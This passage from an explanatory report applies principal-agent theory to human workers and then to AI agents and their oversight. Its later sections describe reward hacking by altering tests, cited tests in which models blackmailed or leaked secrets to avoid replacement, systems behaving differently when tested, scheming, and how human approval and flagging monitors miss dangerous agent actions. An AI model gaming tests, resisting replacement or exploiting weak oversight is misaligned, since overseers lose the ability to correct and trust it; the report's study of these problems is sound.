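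In February 2026 Karnataka announced a new attendance system for doctors in government hospitals, this time with facial recognition. Annapurna (2026), in *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance*, reports that the department was responding to complaints about doctors who arrived late, left early, or registered attendance without staying. The department plans to base each doctor's salary on the days and hours the system verifies, and has threatened disciplinary and legal action for repeated violations. Tying pay directly to the record makes the scheme more like the one that worked for the teachers in Rajasthan. But doctors also have legitimate reasons to be away, so someone will have to approve exceptions, and that person may find it easier to excuse a doctor than to replace her.

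## When monitoring makes performance worse

Karnataka's health department got little for its money from the fingerprint readers, but monitoring can also make the work a principal gets worse. Agents may neglect whatever she cannot measure, or stop looking for good ideas once she knows enough to overrule them. Monitoring may also offend agents who were already working hard, encourage them to do what looks right, make a threat harder to carry out, or lead agents to hide methods that work. The evidence for these effects varies in strength.

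### Lost goodwill

Most of the models so far assume that an agent does only what pay or fear makes worthwhile. Many people do more than that, but some of them stop when they feel distrusted. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld measured this in a laboratory experiment, which they published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Each agent received 120 units of money and chose how much of it, x, to give up. The principal received twice that amount:

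agent's income = 120 − x

principal's income = 2x

Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave him free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 units depending on the version of the experiment. A selfish agent would give exactly the minimum, or nothing if left free. A minimum of 10 would earn the principal 20 units from such an agent.

In the experiment, agents gave an average of 23 units when free to choose and 17.5 when the principal required at least 10, so the principal's average income fell from 46 to 35. A minimum of 5 reduced the average gift even more, from about 25 units to 12, but a minimum of 20 raised it from about 17 to 25.

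These results make sense if control affects selfish and generous agents differently. Suppose selfish agents give nothing when free and 10 under a minimum of 10, while generous agents give 30 when free but only 15 under the minimum, because they resent it. The principal gains 10 from each selfish agent and loses 15 from each generous one, so the minimum benefits the principal only if more than 60 per cent of agents are selfish. A higher minimum gets more from the selfish agents and limits how far the resentful ones can reduce what they give.

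Later experiments found weaker effects. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the version with a minimum of 10 in *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study*. In 2012, Ziegelmeyer and other colleagues published four repetitions of the versions with the two lower minimums. These largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, because some people give less when a principal controls them. But the costs were usually too small to outweigh the direct benefit of the minimum, so a principal should not generally expect to lose money by imposing one. FORRT's atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

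The experiment is also only indirect evidence about monitoring. The principal learned what the agent gave whether or not she imposed a minimum, so the minimum limited his choice without making him easier to observe. Boly (2025), in *On the incentive effects of monitoring*, also objects that most such experiments ask people to choose a number that stands for effort. People may not care about that task for its own sake, and if they don't, they have no intrinsic motivation for monitoring to undermine.

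### Trackers on Liberian trucks

*Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation* (de Rochambeau, 2017) describes an experiment with 150 trucks in Liberia, where rain often turns dirt roads to mud, so managers can infer little about a driver from a late arrival. Only 21 per cent of the drivers received any performance pay, and it made up less than 5 per cent of their wages. Managers of randomly chosen trucks could have a free GPS tracker installed that would show them the truck's position in real time.

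The trackers raised drivers' average speed by 58 per cent, partly because drivers took shorter breaks. Accidents and maintenance costs did not rise. Yet managers turned down free trackers for 35 per cent of eligible trucks.

De Rochambeau explains the refusals with a model in which some drivers like to work hard and want their manager to know it. A driver who works hard when nobody is watching shows that he does not need watching. Once his truck has a tracker, the manager cannot tell whether he is conscientious or just afraid of getting caught. The tracker makes him work for fear of getting caught but removes his chance to show he is conscientious, so a driver who cares a great deal about his manager's opinion may end up working less.

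The managers' choices fit this explanation. They tended to put trackers on the trucks of drivers who had been slower, had had more accidents and had broken more rules. They also reported worse relationships with these drivers, who typically came from a different county. Monitored drivers who had performed well beforehand gained little or no speed. They became less likely to follow rules such as the ban on unauthorised passengers, and took less care of their trucks. They were also less satisfied with their jobs and got on less well with their managers.

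The good drivers neglected their trucks without gaining much speed, which lost goodwill explains better than Holmström and Milgrom's model of jobs with several tasks. Under that model, drivers would move effort from looking after the truck, which the tracker didn't record, to driving it, which the tracker did record. If the good drivers had simply done that, they should have become faster.

The finding about good drivers is less certain than the average gain, because it comes from comparisons within a fairly small sample. The figures for speed come from interviews with drivers and managers, since trucks in the comparison group had no trackers. The 58 per cent estimate also holds only if the offer had no effect on trucks whose managers refused it. A driver who heard that his manager had turned down a tracker might have taken the refusal as a compliment and worked harder.

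Kenyan minibus drivers, by contrast, mostly welcomed the tracker, perhaps because it let careful drivers prove that they drove well. Many Liberian managers already knew which drivers were good, so those drivers could only see a tracker as a sign of distrust.

Distance may also reduce the harm that monitoring does to performance. The economist Bruno Frey argued in the 1990s that control is less likely to backfire when the relationship between principal and agent is impersonal. On this view, a merchant who has never met his representative has less goodwill to lose by sending an inspector than one who employs his nephew.

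### Doing what looks right

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes information about what an agent did from information about its consequences. If the principal sees the action, an agent who wants to seem competent may do what people would expect of an able agent, even when he has private evidence against it.

Suppose pepper is the better purchase in 70 per cent of seasons and nutmeg in the rest. Half of all representatives are able and always judge correctly which is better, while the other half are right 60 per cent of the time. Neither the merchant nor the representative knows which kind the representative is. A representative who follows his own judgement is right 80 per cent of the time on average. When he favours nutmeg, there is a 63 per cent chance that nutmeg is better, so the merchant would want him to buy it.

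Now suppose the merchant must decide whether to reappoint his representative knowing only which spice he bought. If all representatives followed their own judgement, the able ones would buy nutmeg in 30 per cent of seasons and the others in 46 per cent. The merchant would lower his estimate of the chance that his representative is able from 50 to 39 per cent if he bought nutmeg, and raise it to 56 per cent if he bought pepper. A representative who wants to keep his post therefore buys pepper even when he thinks nutmeg is the better purchase.

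The merchant now gets the better spice in only 70 per cent of seasons instead of 80. He also learns nothing about which representatives are able, because they all buy pepper. Prat identifies both losses: agents make worse decisions and are harder to evaluate.

The problem disappears in this example if the merchant waits until he has sold the cargo and can tell whether the representative chose correctly. A correct purchase of either spice then raises the representative's estimated probability of being competent to 62.5 per cent, while a wrong one lowers it to zero. The representative does best to buy whichever spice he thinks is better, even if the merchant also sees what he bought. Prat finds more generally that information about actions and information about consequences complement each other. A telegram reporting the purchase months before the cargo arrives may therefore encourage conformity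 if the merchant uses it to decide whom to reappoint.

The principal sometimes does better by committing not to observe the action at all. Prat applies this to investment funds. Pension trustees typically see more of their fund managers' trades than mutual fund investors do, and studies had found that mutual funds systematically outperformed pension funds. The theory fits that pattern, but the two kinds of fund also differ in their clients and fees, so the comparison is weak evidence for conformity.

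This kind of harm occurs only when the agent knows something the principal does not and cares about looking competent. A camera that records whether a teacher came to school is unlikely to cause it, because she needs no special judgement to know she should be there.

### Knowing too much to punish

Under Holmström's informativeness principle, extra information cannot hurt a principal who can commit in advance to how she will use it, because she can write a contract that ignores it. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that if she cannot commit, cheaper information about an agent's performance may weaken his incentives. A principal who knows why an agent failed may have a good reason to forgive him, and an agent who expects forgiveness has less reason to work.

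Suppose a merchant hires a representative for a year and then decides whether to keep him for a second and final year. Half of recruits are able. An able one earns the merchant £200 a year if he works hard and £160 if he does not, while an inept one earns £80 either way. An able representative has a bad year two times in ten if he works hard and five times in ten if he does not. An inept one has a bad year eight times in ten. Nobody works hard in the second year, because there is no further reappointment to earn. Reappointment is worth £100 to the representative, and hard work costs him £20.

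If the merchant sees only whether the year was good or bad, he will dismiss the representative after a bad year. The representative then has only a 20 per cent chance of being able, so he would bring in £96 on average in the second year, compared with £120 from a new recruit. Slacking raises an able representative's chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points, which costs him £30 on average, so he works hard.

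Now suppose an inspector tells the merchant, free of charge, whether the representative is able. The merchant will keep an able representative even after a bad year, since he is worth £160 and a recruit is worth only £120. The representative knows that if he is able, a bad year won't get him dismissed, so he slacks.

| Merchant's average income | Without the inspector's report | With the inspector's report |
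|---|---|---|
| First year | £140 | £120 |
| Second year | £132 | £140 |
| Total | £272 | £260 |

The report gains the merchant £8 by helping him choose whom to keep, but it costs him £20 in lost first-year effort. He could promise to dismiss anyone who has a bad year, but dismissing an able representative to keep that promise would cost him £40. A merchant who employs many representatives might accept that cost to preserve his reputation. Others could write the penalty into a contract that is hard to renegotiate.

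The inspector in this example reports on ability. If he reported on effort instead, the merchant could dismiss agents for slacking, and the threat of dismissal would be stronger. A principal should therefore worry most about information that gives her a reason to keep an agent who has failed.

Crémer's argument is theoretical, and the cases that resemble it have other explanations. For example, supervisors in Rajasthan excused many of the nurses' absences, but they may have done so because they didn't care about attendance. A later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009), showed that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows.

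### Hiding methods that work

Agents may also conceal good work if it breaks the rules. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in China that was the world's second-largest producer of mobile phones. He placed observers on the assembly lines to work alongside the regular staff. Workers had developed faster methods than the official ones. They used these when managers were away and returned to the official procedure when managers were watching, to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

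Bernstein then hung curtains around four production lines. The workers could still see one another, but managers could no longer see them. Productivity rose by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the Los Angeles public radio station LAist, which interviewed him. Managers could still count the finished phones, so the curtains hid the workers' actions but not their results. Prat's theory suggests that hiding actions is safer than hiding results.

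The curtains also blocked out distractions and may have made each line feel more like a team, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from workers no longer having to hide their methods. Four lines in one factory are also a small sample. The result is most likely to apply where faults show up quickly, because workers hidden from view can also cut corners. Giving a nineteenth-century customs collector the same privacy, for example, would mostly have helped him undervalue cargoes.

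Privacy also has a drawback even when workers use it well, because workers on one line who find a better method may never share it with the rest of the factory. Managers could instead reward workers for revealing such methods, but this would work only if the workers believed that they would not be punished for breaking the rules or given a higher target afterwards.

Bernstein's later review, *Making Transparency Transparent*, describes a shift in management from observing an organisation's results to observing individuals' activities in detail. That shift increases the danger of conformity and concealment.

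### The average effect of electronic monitoring

These studies describe particular workplaces or models, so they do not show how often monitoring backfires. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a broader view. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples of workers in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, and monitored workers reported more stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) examined 70 samples and found an average correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, which is effectively zero, and 0.11 between monitoring and stress.

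An older meta-analysis by Carroll (2006) was more favourable. It looked at electronic monitoring as a way of giving workers feedback, and found that more monitoring was associated with better performance. The difference may be that workers benefit from monitoring when the data shows them how to improve.

Monitoring can have an average effect of zero because it raises some workers' output and lowers others'. Suppose all workers in a firm produce the same amount, and monitoring raises output by 20 per cent among the one-fifth who had been slacking but lowers it by 5 per cent among the rest, who resent it. Total output does not change. If the firm could monitor only the slackers, total output would rise by 4 per cent. The Liberian managers seem to have understood this when they chose which trucks to track.

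The meta-analyses therefore do not contradict the experiments in which cameras reduced teachers' absence or software reduced restaurant theft. The employers in those experiments had a serious, well-defined problem, and their data recorded the misconduct itself. Many other workplaces may have little misconduct to prevent, or their managers may collect data without a clear idea of how to use them. In an earlier version of their analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with higher performance. Workers had more positive attitudes where employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

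*Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) found that closer monitoring of workers in China improved the quality of their work but made them more likely to quit. Whether that is worthwhile for an employer depends on the cost of training replacements and on who leaves. If the best workers can most easily find other jobs, an employer may get better work from each person who stays and still end up with a weaker workforce. A 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office, summarised by HR Dive, warned that digital surveillance can also raise workers' anxiety and risk of injury by pushing them to work faster.

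## Which tools carry over from human agents to AI agents

Most of the tools for controlling human agents change what the agent stands to gain or lose, so they work only if the agent wants something. An AI agent draws no salary, owns nothing it could post as a bond and has no other job to go to. But a user who delegates a task to an AI agent is usually dealing with two agents, the AI system that does the work and its provider, the company that runs the system and charges for it. The provider wants money and customers, so the older tools work on it much as they did on a merchant's representative, while the system itself needs different ones.

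| Tool for a human agent | Nearest equivalent for the AI system | Nearest equivalent for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for results | Training on scored tasks | A price that depends on results |
| Dismissal | Withdrawal or retraining | Loss of the customer |
| Bond | None | Liability for harm |
| Trust built on a record | Tests and past use of the same version | Reputation |
| Limits on discretion | Permissions and spending caps | Contract terms |
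| Observation | Logs of its actions | Audits |

### Training in place of pay

Developers train many AI systems by having them attempt tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the systems so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Scoring serves some of the same purposes as pay. But an employee works harder because he expects a bonus, whereas training changes the system's habits, which remain after the scoring stops.

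Workers whose pay depends on results need extra money for bearing risk, a cost that training an AI system avoids. A developer can base the training score entirely on results because the system will not turn down the job, although noisy scores slow training.

Measuring the right thing is still difficult with AI agents. Suppose a programming agent scores a point whenever a program passes its tests. It can earn the point by repairing the program or by altering the tests, and training will strengthen whichever it does. Altering the tests is an example of what AI researchers call reward hacking. It resembles the customs collector's undervaluing of cargoes, except that the AI agent need not have planned it.

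Promising a reward in the instructions is much cheaper than training, but there is little evidence that it works. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gave AI models 60 office tasks with answers a program could check, such as finding a time when several people could meet. In some runs, Su added a warning to the instructions that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The agents succeeded on 90 per cent of tasks without the warning and 87 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test of this size could have missed a small effect.

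In other runs, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger computing budget, and let the agents try again after a failed check. Success rose to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. The whole gain came from 15 scheduling tasks, because the weaker model had already solved the other 45. The agents had not earned these resources by good conduct, so the result shows that better tools help, not that AI agents respond to incentives.

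Su proposes that a long-lived personal agent earn its computing budget and permissions through a record of checked work. He tested the full proposal only in a simulation, with agents he had programmed to respond to incentives. Even there, changing the bonus or the weight agents put on their future had almost no effect on the return. The simulated gains came mainly from matching resources and permissions to each task.

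### Withdrawal and retraining in place of dismissal

Dismissing a dishonest representative removes him and frightens the others. Withdrawing an AI system removes it whether or not the system cares about being withdrawn. One withdrawal can also remove every copy, which no merchant could do with a ring of corrupt clerks. But the copies all share the same faults, which continue to do damage until someone notices. If 10,000 copies each make one bad purchase an hour and nobody notices for a day, they will make 240,000 bad purchases.

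Retraining has no close equivalent among the older tools, since a merchant could lecture a clerk but could not directly adjust the clerk's habits. But it corrects only the misconduct that the developer's checks detect. If the checks score some kinds of cheating as successes, further training makes those kinds more common.

Deterrence, by contrast, requires a system that acts as though it wants to keep running. In Su's theory, an agent that puts enough weight on its future will work well today even if the principal checks only some of its work. Su also warns that the same agent has a reason to resist being switched off. The representative in the earlier example had a similar motive, since he would have paid an auditor up to £441 to suppress a truthful report.

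This concern has some experimental support. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulated tests in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Making an AI agent value its job so that it fears dismissal could therefore cause the misconduct that the threat was meant to prevent. It seems safer to threaten the provider with lost business, since it already wants to keep its customers and cannot as easily stop them from leaving.

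### Provider liability in place of a bond

The provider can promise to pay for harm that its system causes, and a court can make it pay even if it hasn't promised. As with a bond, the payment has to be large enough to offset the chance that nobody discovers the misconduct. Suppose a provider saves 2 cents a task by secretly using a cheaper model, and users discover one such substitution in a thousand. Liability deters this only if each discovery costs the provider at least $20. If the contract limits compensation to a $1 fee, liability deters only substitutions that save up to a tenth of a cent per task.

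Liability differs from a bond in who holds the money. The Royal African Company already had John Carter's £1,000 when he sailed, whereas a user has to claim compensation from an AI provider afterwards and show that the system, not her instructions, was at fault. A provider also can't pay more than it owns, so liability does less to deter rare failures whose damage would exceed the provider's assets.

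### Trust built on a record

A developer can run an AI system through thousands of test tasks before anyone uses it, whereas a merchant learned about his representative one voyage at a time. If the system commits no violations in 3,000 independent trials, its true violation rate is probably below 0.1 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). That is far better evidence than any reference a clerk could provide. But at that rate, a system that handles a million tasks a day could commit up to 1,000 violations daily.

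The calculation assumes that later tasks resemble the tests and that the system stays the same. A provider may replace the model behind a service while keeping its name, much as a trusted representative might send someone else in his place. The system may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Rauba and colleagues treat this as hidden information about the agent's type, since a misaligned system could behave well until it had gained trust or wider access.

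### Limits and observation

Limits on discretion carry over most directly, because software can enforce them at the moment the agent acts. A merchant had to wait for the ship to come home before he could weigh the pepper, but a payment system can refuse any purchase above $500. Su's proposal ranks permissions in levels, from reading files to drafting and sending messages, then running programs, then spending money or deleting data. The user would have to approve every action at the last level. An agent would move up the levels as its checked record grew and down after an incident.

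A limit protects the user only against actions its designer thought of. An agent forbidden to spend money might still commit its user to a costly obligation by email. Tighter limits will also make the agent stop and ask more often.

Observation also carries over, though it is limited by how fast people can read the logs. Lost goodwill from monitoring is probably a smaller concern than it was with the Liberian drivers. Conformity may be a larger concern, because developers often train systems on people's judgements of how good an answer looks.

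### Why an AI agent may not do what the user wants

A human agent's bias usually comes from his own interests, such as a commission from a pepper dealer. An AI agent can depart from the user's wishes for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Instructions may be wrong or incomplete. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, resembles the problem of incomplete contracts. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. A merchant who tells his representative to buy pepper cheaply doesn't need to add that robbing the dealer is off limits, because law and custom already forbid it. An AI system given a goal does not automatically infer these unstated limits. On this view, clearer instructions help but can never be complete, so the system also needs some way to learn what people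 would have wanted.

The system may instead have learned an unwanted goal or habit in training, in which case it might understand a clear instruction and still not follow it. Better wording would help little, and the developer would need to find the goal or habit and train it away.

The provider may also have its own interests. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) points out that most users did not build the agents they rely on. Developers, platforms and advertisers could be "shadow principals", whose wishes an agent might serve while appearing to work only for the user. Advertisers now pay websites to attract human attention. If agents start visiting the websites instead, advertisers may pay for influence over the agents. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure how often it does. Where it does happen,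 the user cannot retrain the system herself, because the provider controls the training, so she needs disclosure, liability or a competing provider.

### Recommendations that rise with the user's wealth

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour which of these causes is responsible. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested 13 AI models as personal shopping agents. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, half of them wealthy and half in financial trouble. The users also differed in their jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. Each user made the same kind of request, for example by mentioning a meeting in Chicago, and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, monthly health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. Depending on the run, the agent could look up the user's profile, read the user's emails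 or do neither.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category where their results were usable. The table shows the difference in average recommended price between wealthy and poor users for three of the models.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights when the user asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
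| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

The first two columns of prices do not prove that the agents served anyone badly, since the user had not mentioned price and a wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat. However, compared with recommendations made without any personal information, the recommended flights cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and only $51 less for poor users.

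The result in the last column is harder to excuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users, though both groups had asked for the cheapest. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheap relative to the user's wealth. Stating a maximum price as a number nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The merchant's limit of 80 tons worked the same way, by leaving the agent less to interpret.

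These results can be explained without commercial interest. The flights were fictitious, nobody paid a commission, and the instructions did not tell the agents to sell more. Models from different companies also tended to favour the same users, which suggests that similar training gave them a similar tendency, although the study did not examine their training. A provider that earned commissions would have little reason to remove that tendency.

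Blocking the financial part of the profile almost eliminated the gaps in flight prices. Blocking only the user's employment details did not help, and raised GPT-5.5's gap in insurance prices by 40 per cent. Agents could also infer wealth from ordinary emails. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a larger gap after reading two emails than after reading the full inbox, perhaps because it opened the financial emails first.

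These findings complicate the earlier advice that a principal who sends her agent more facts can delegate more. That advice treated the agent's bias as fixed, but in this study facts that could help the agent choose well also made it more biased. The study used invented users and single requests, so it does not show how much real customers overpay.

### A contract for a service the user cannot see inside

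A user who pays a provider faces a more familiar problem, because the provider does respond to money. Many providers charge by the token, the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. This rewards long answers and lets a provider keep the savings if it secretly uses a cheaper model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a contract that pays for quality instead. The provider chooses the model and the number of tokens to use, and the user sees only the output's quality.

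For a given model, quality rises with tokens but levels off:

quality = M·(1 − e^(−k·x))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k is how quickly it gets there and x is the number of useful tokens. The model also uses up b tokens before it produces anything of value. If the user pays a share α of the value of the output and each token costs the provider c, the provider earns

α·M·(1 − e^(−k·x)) − c·(x + b)

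The provider adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which happens when α·M·k·e^(−k·x) = c. With τ = c/(M·k), the quality at that point is M·(1 − τ/α). A larger share α therefore induces more effort, but with diminishing returns.

The provider then uses whichever model gives it the higher maximum profit. If the stronger model costs more to use, the provider uses the cheaper one when the share α is low and may switch at some higher share, where quality jumps. If the user could choose the model herself, she would keep the most by setting α to the square root of τ. Since she can't, she has to compare the square root of τ for the cheaper model with the share that makes the provider switch.

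Sreenivas and Larson estimated M, k and b for several small models that anyone can download. The next table applies their estimates for two of Meta's Llama models to mathematics problems. They assumed the larger model costs four times as much per token. Profits and values are in units worth one percentage point of accuracy.

| Share paid | Model the provider uses | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Provider's profit | User keeps |
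|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Smaller | 513 | 43% | 3.5 | 37.2 |
| 23% | Smaller | 606 | 46% | 7.5 | 35.3 |
| 37% | Larger | 594 | 71% | 14.2 | 44.5 |

Raising the share from 14 to 23 per cent leaves the user worse off, because the user gets only a little more effort from the same model. Raising it to 37 per cent makes the provider switch models, and the user gains even after paying more. A user who tried only small increases might conclude that paying for quality does not work.

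If she could verify which model the provider had used, she could insist on the larger one at a share of 23 per cent and keep 49.0. A reliable check would be worth up to 4.5 to her. She could not identify the model by counting tokens, because the provider uses about as many with the smaller model at 23 per cent as with the larger one at 37 per cent.

Here the user pays the provider less than the full value because she cannot charge the provider in advance. In the linear pay model, the reason for sharing the value was risk aversion, which nobody has here. If the user could charge an entrance fee, much as Becker and Stigler suggested charging recruits, she would let the provider keep everything it produced. The provider would then choose the best AI model and the right effort by itself.

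Sreenivas and Larson tested whether a simple learning program in the provider's place would find the predicted strategy. With the two Llama models, the program switched at a share of 41 per cent rather than the predicted 37. Three larger language models, asked to make the provider's choices, chose the stronger model more often as the share rose but used too few tokens. The tests show that software can roughly find the predicted strategy, but they involved no real companies or customers.

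The contract also works only if the user can measure quality. Mathematics problems have answer keys, but a client may not know for years whether an AI agent drafted a sound legal agreement. A fixed cost per check does not change the best share, but the arrangement stops being worthwhile once the check costs more than the user would otherwise keep.

### The dispute over whether the theory fits

This contract model treats the provider as the agent and needs no assumption about what the AI system wants. Researchers disagree more about applying the theory to the system itself, especially if it becomes far more capable than the people it works for.

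The economist Robin Hanson holds that the losses people suffer from delegating to agents are limited in ordinary cases. He argues that anyone who expects much larger losses from AI should explain why AI differs so radically from the cases economists have studied. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some come to seek influence for its own sake.

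Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the disagreement in 2020. They report Christiano's view that his scenario does not need unusually large losses on any one task. AI agents would keep ordinary "agency rents", the gains an agent makes because the principal cannot control him perfectly. The main damage would come later, from what the agents did with the influence they had accumulated. Similarly, a merchant might tolerate a representative who skims £50 a year, unable to tell from his accounts that the man was saving up to found a rival company. Standard models estimate agency rents but do not cover the later damage. They also do not settle how large the rents would be for AI agents, since tasks that are hard to check would raise them and competition between easily copied agents would lower them.

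Carlier and Davidson found the theory even less informative about sudden disasters. Nearly all its models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if she cannot see which one he takes, but the feared disasters involve actions that nobody thought of. Carlier and Davidson cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is told to reverse the acidification of the oceans and does so by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

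Hanson replied that ordinary agents also surprise their principals, so if leaving such surprises out of models had hidden much, economists would have had good reason to include them. He added that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. This is a fair defence of the theory as a way of reasoning, but such a model can't establish how large the loss would be, because that depends on how harmful the unforeseen action is, which the modeller has to assume.

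Another objection is that the theory assumes somebody can enforce the contract, which may not be true when the agent is a very powerful AI system. One answer is that people will mostly direct AI systems by shaping their motives, so there will be no legal contract to enforce. The difficulty then moves to training, which may not produce the motives the developer intended. Carlier and Davidson also expected people to stop using AI agents they could not control. This assumes that people would notice the problem in time and that competition would not push them to keep using the agents.

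Rauba and colleagues argue that principal-agent theory applies to systems where one AI agent delegates work to others. Each subordinate sees documents and tool results that the supervisor does not. If 20 subordinates each read 100,000 tokens, a supervisor with a limit of a million tokens cannot hold all of that material at once. Rauba and colleagues argue that if the agents' goals also differ, scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals) is a form of hidden action or hidden information. They recommend borrowing the theory's remedies, such as audits, reputation scores and tournaments.

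They argue for this approach but do not test it. They answer the objection that AI agents may not be rational by noting that developers train them to maximise an objective. But a system trained on a score does not necessarily keep seeking rewards once it is in use, and Su's agents did no better when told that a bonus was at stake. Tournaments and reputation scores would have to influence the agents through training or the resources they receive, and researchers would need to show that this happens.

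Carlier and Davidson also suggested looking for evidence in the history of rulers killed by their own guards. A guard has to be armed and close to the ruler to do his job, so the ruler cannot remove the danger by limiting what the guard can do.

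## How AI agents are monitored and where monitoring falls short

An AI agent that maintains a company's programs needs access it could misuse, as a ruler's guard does, so the company has to know how the agent uses that access. A computer can record every file the agent opens, every command it runs and every message it sends, but someone still has to read the record in time and understand it.

Companies and users have six main ways to oversee an agent.

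| Method | What the principal sees | How soon | Cost in attention | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Only the attempts that the software refuses | Before the action | Low, once she has set them | Misuse of the access the agent has |
| Approval | One proposed action at a time | Before the action | One decision per request | Harm spread over many actions, and requests she approves out of habit |
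| Live review | Plans and actions as they appear | Within seconds or minutes | Constant | Mistakes that look normal at a glance |
| Logs | Whatever the system recorded | Hours or months later | High for each task she checks | Harm already done, and anything missing from the record |
| Review by another AI system | The cases it flags | Within seconds | Low, if it flags few | Whatever the reviewing system fails to recognise |
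| Reading the model's reasoning | The steps it writes out as it works | During or after the task | High, unless another AI system reads it | Reasons that the model does not write down |

### Permissions and approvals

Permissions need little attention from the user because the software enforces them, but they protect the user only while they stay narrow. Frequent requests for approval give people a reason to widen the permissions. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that many of those rules in practice allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched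 off.

Users who saw a request approved it 97 per cent of the time. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to judge.

Anthropic tested how closely people check an AI agent's requests for approval. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

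The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and a developer protecting her own files might do better. The fall over the session may be partly due to differences between testers, since those who click quickly see more requests. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent is far too low for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

### How much one person can check

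The work of reviewing agents depends on how many there are (n), how many actions each takes in an hour (a), the share of actions that somebody has to check (f) and the minutes each check takes (m):

minutes of review per hour = n·a·f·m

Suppose an agent takes 120 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to understand one of them. (These figures are invented.)

| Agents | Share of actions checked | Checks per hour | Reviewers needed |
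|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 120 | 4 |
| 1 | 5% | 6 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 5% | 600 | 20 |
| 100 | 1% | 120 | 4 |

Checking every action would take four people per agent, which defeats the purpose of delegating. The company can have software flag suspicious actions and send only those to a person, but then the reviewer mostly sees false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software flags 5 per cent of all actions, including 89 per cent of the dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags 500, of which about nine are dangerous. A reviewer who handles six flags an hour would see a dangerous action about every nine hours.

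If she catches only 13.6 per cent of those, as the testers did, she will stop about one of the ten dangerous actions. If the software instead blocked everything it flags, it would stop about nine of the ten, but it would also block 491 harmless actions. That is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the work, but otherwise the work doesn't get done.

### How much freedom users give their agents

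Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people supervised its agents before the company changed the default. Half of Claude Code's stretches of work lasted about 45 seconds or less before it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

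People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

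This is plausible, but the data do not show whether people interrupt at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction however closely they watch.

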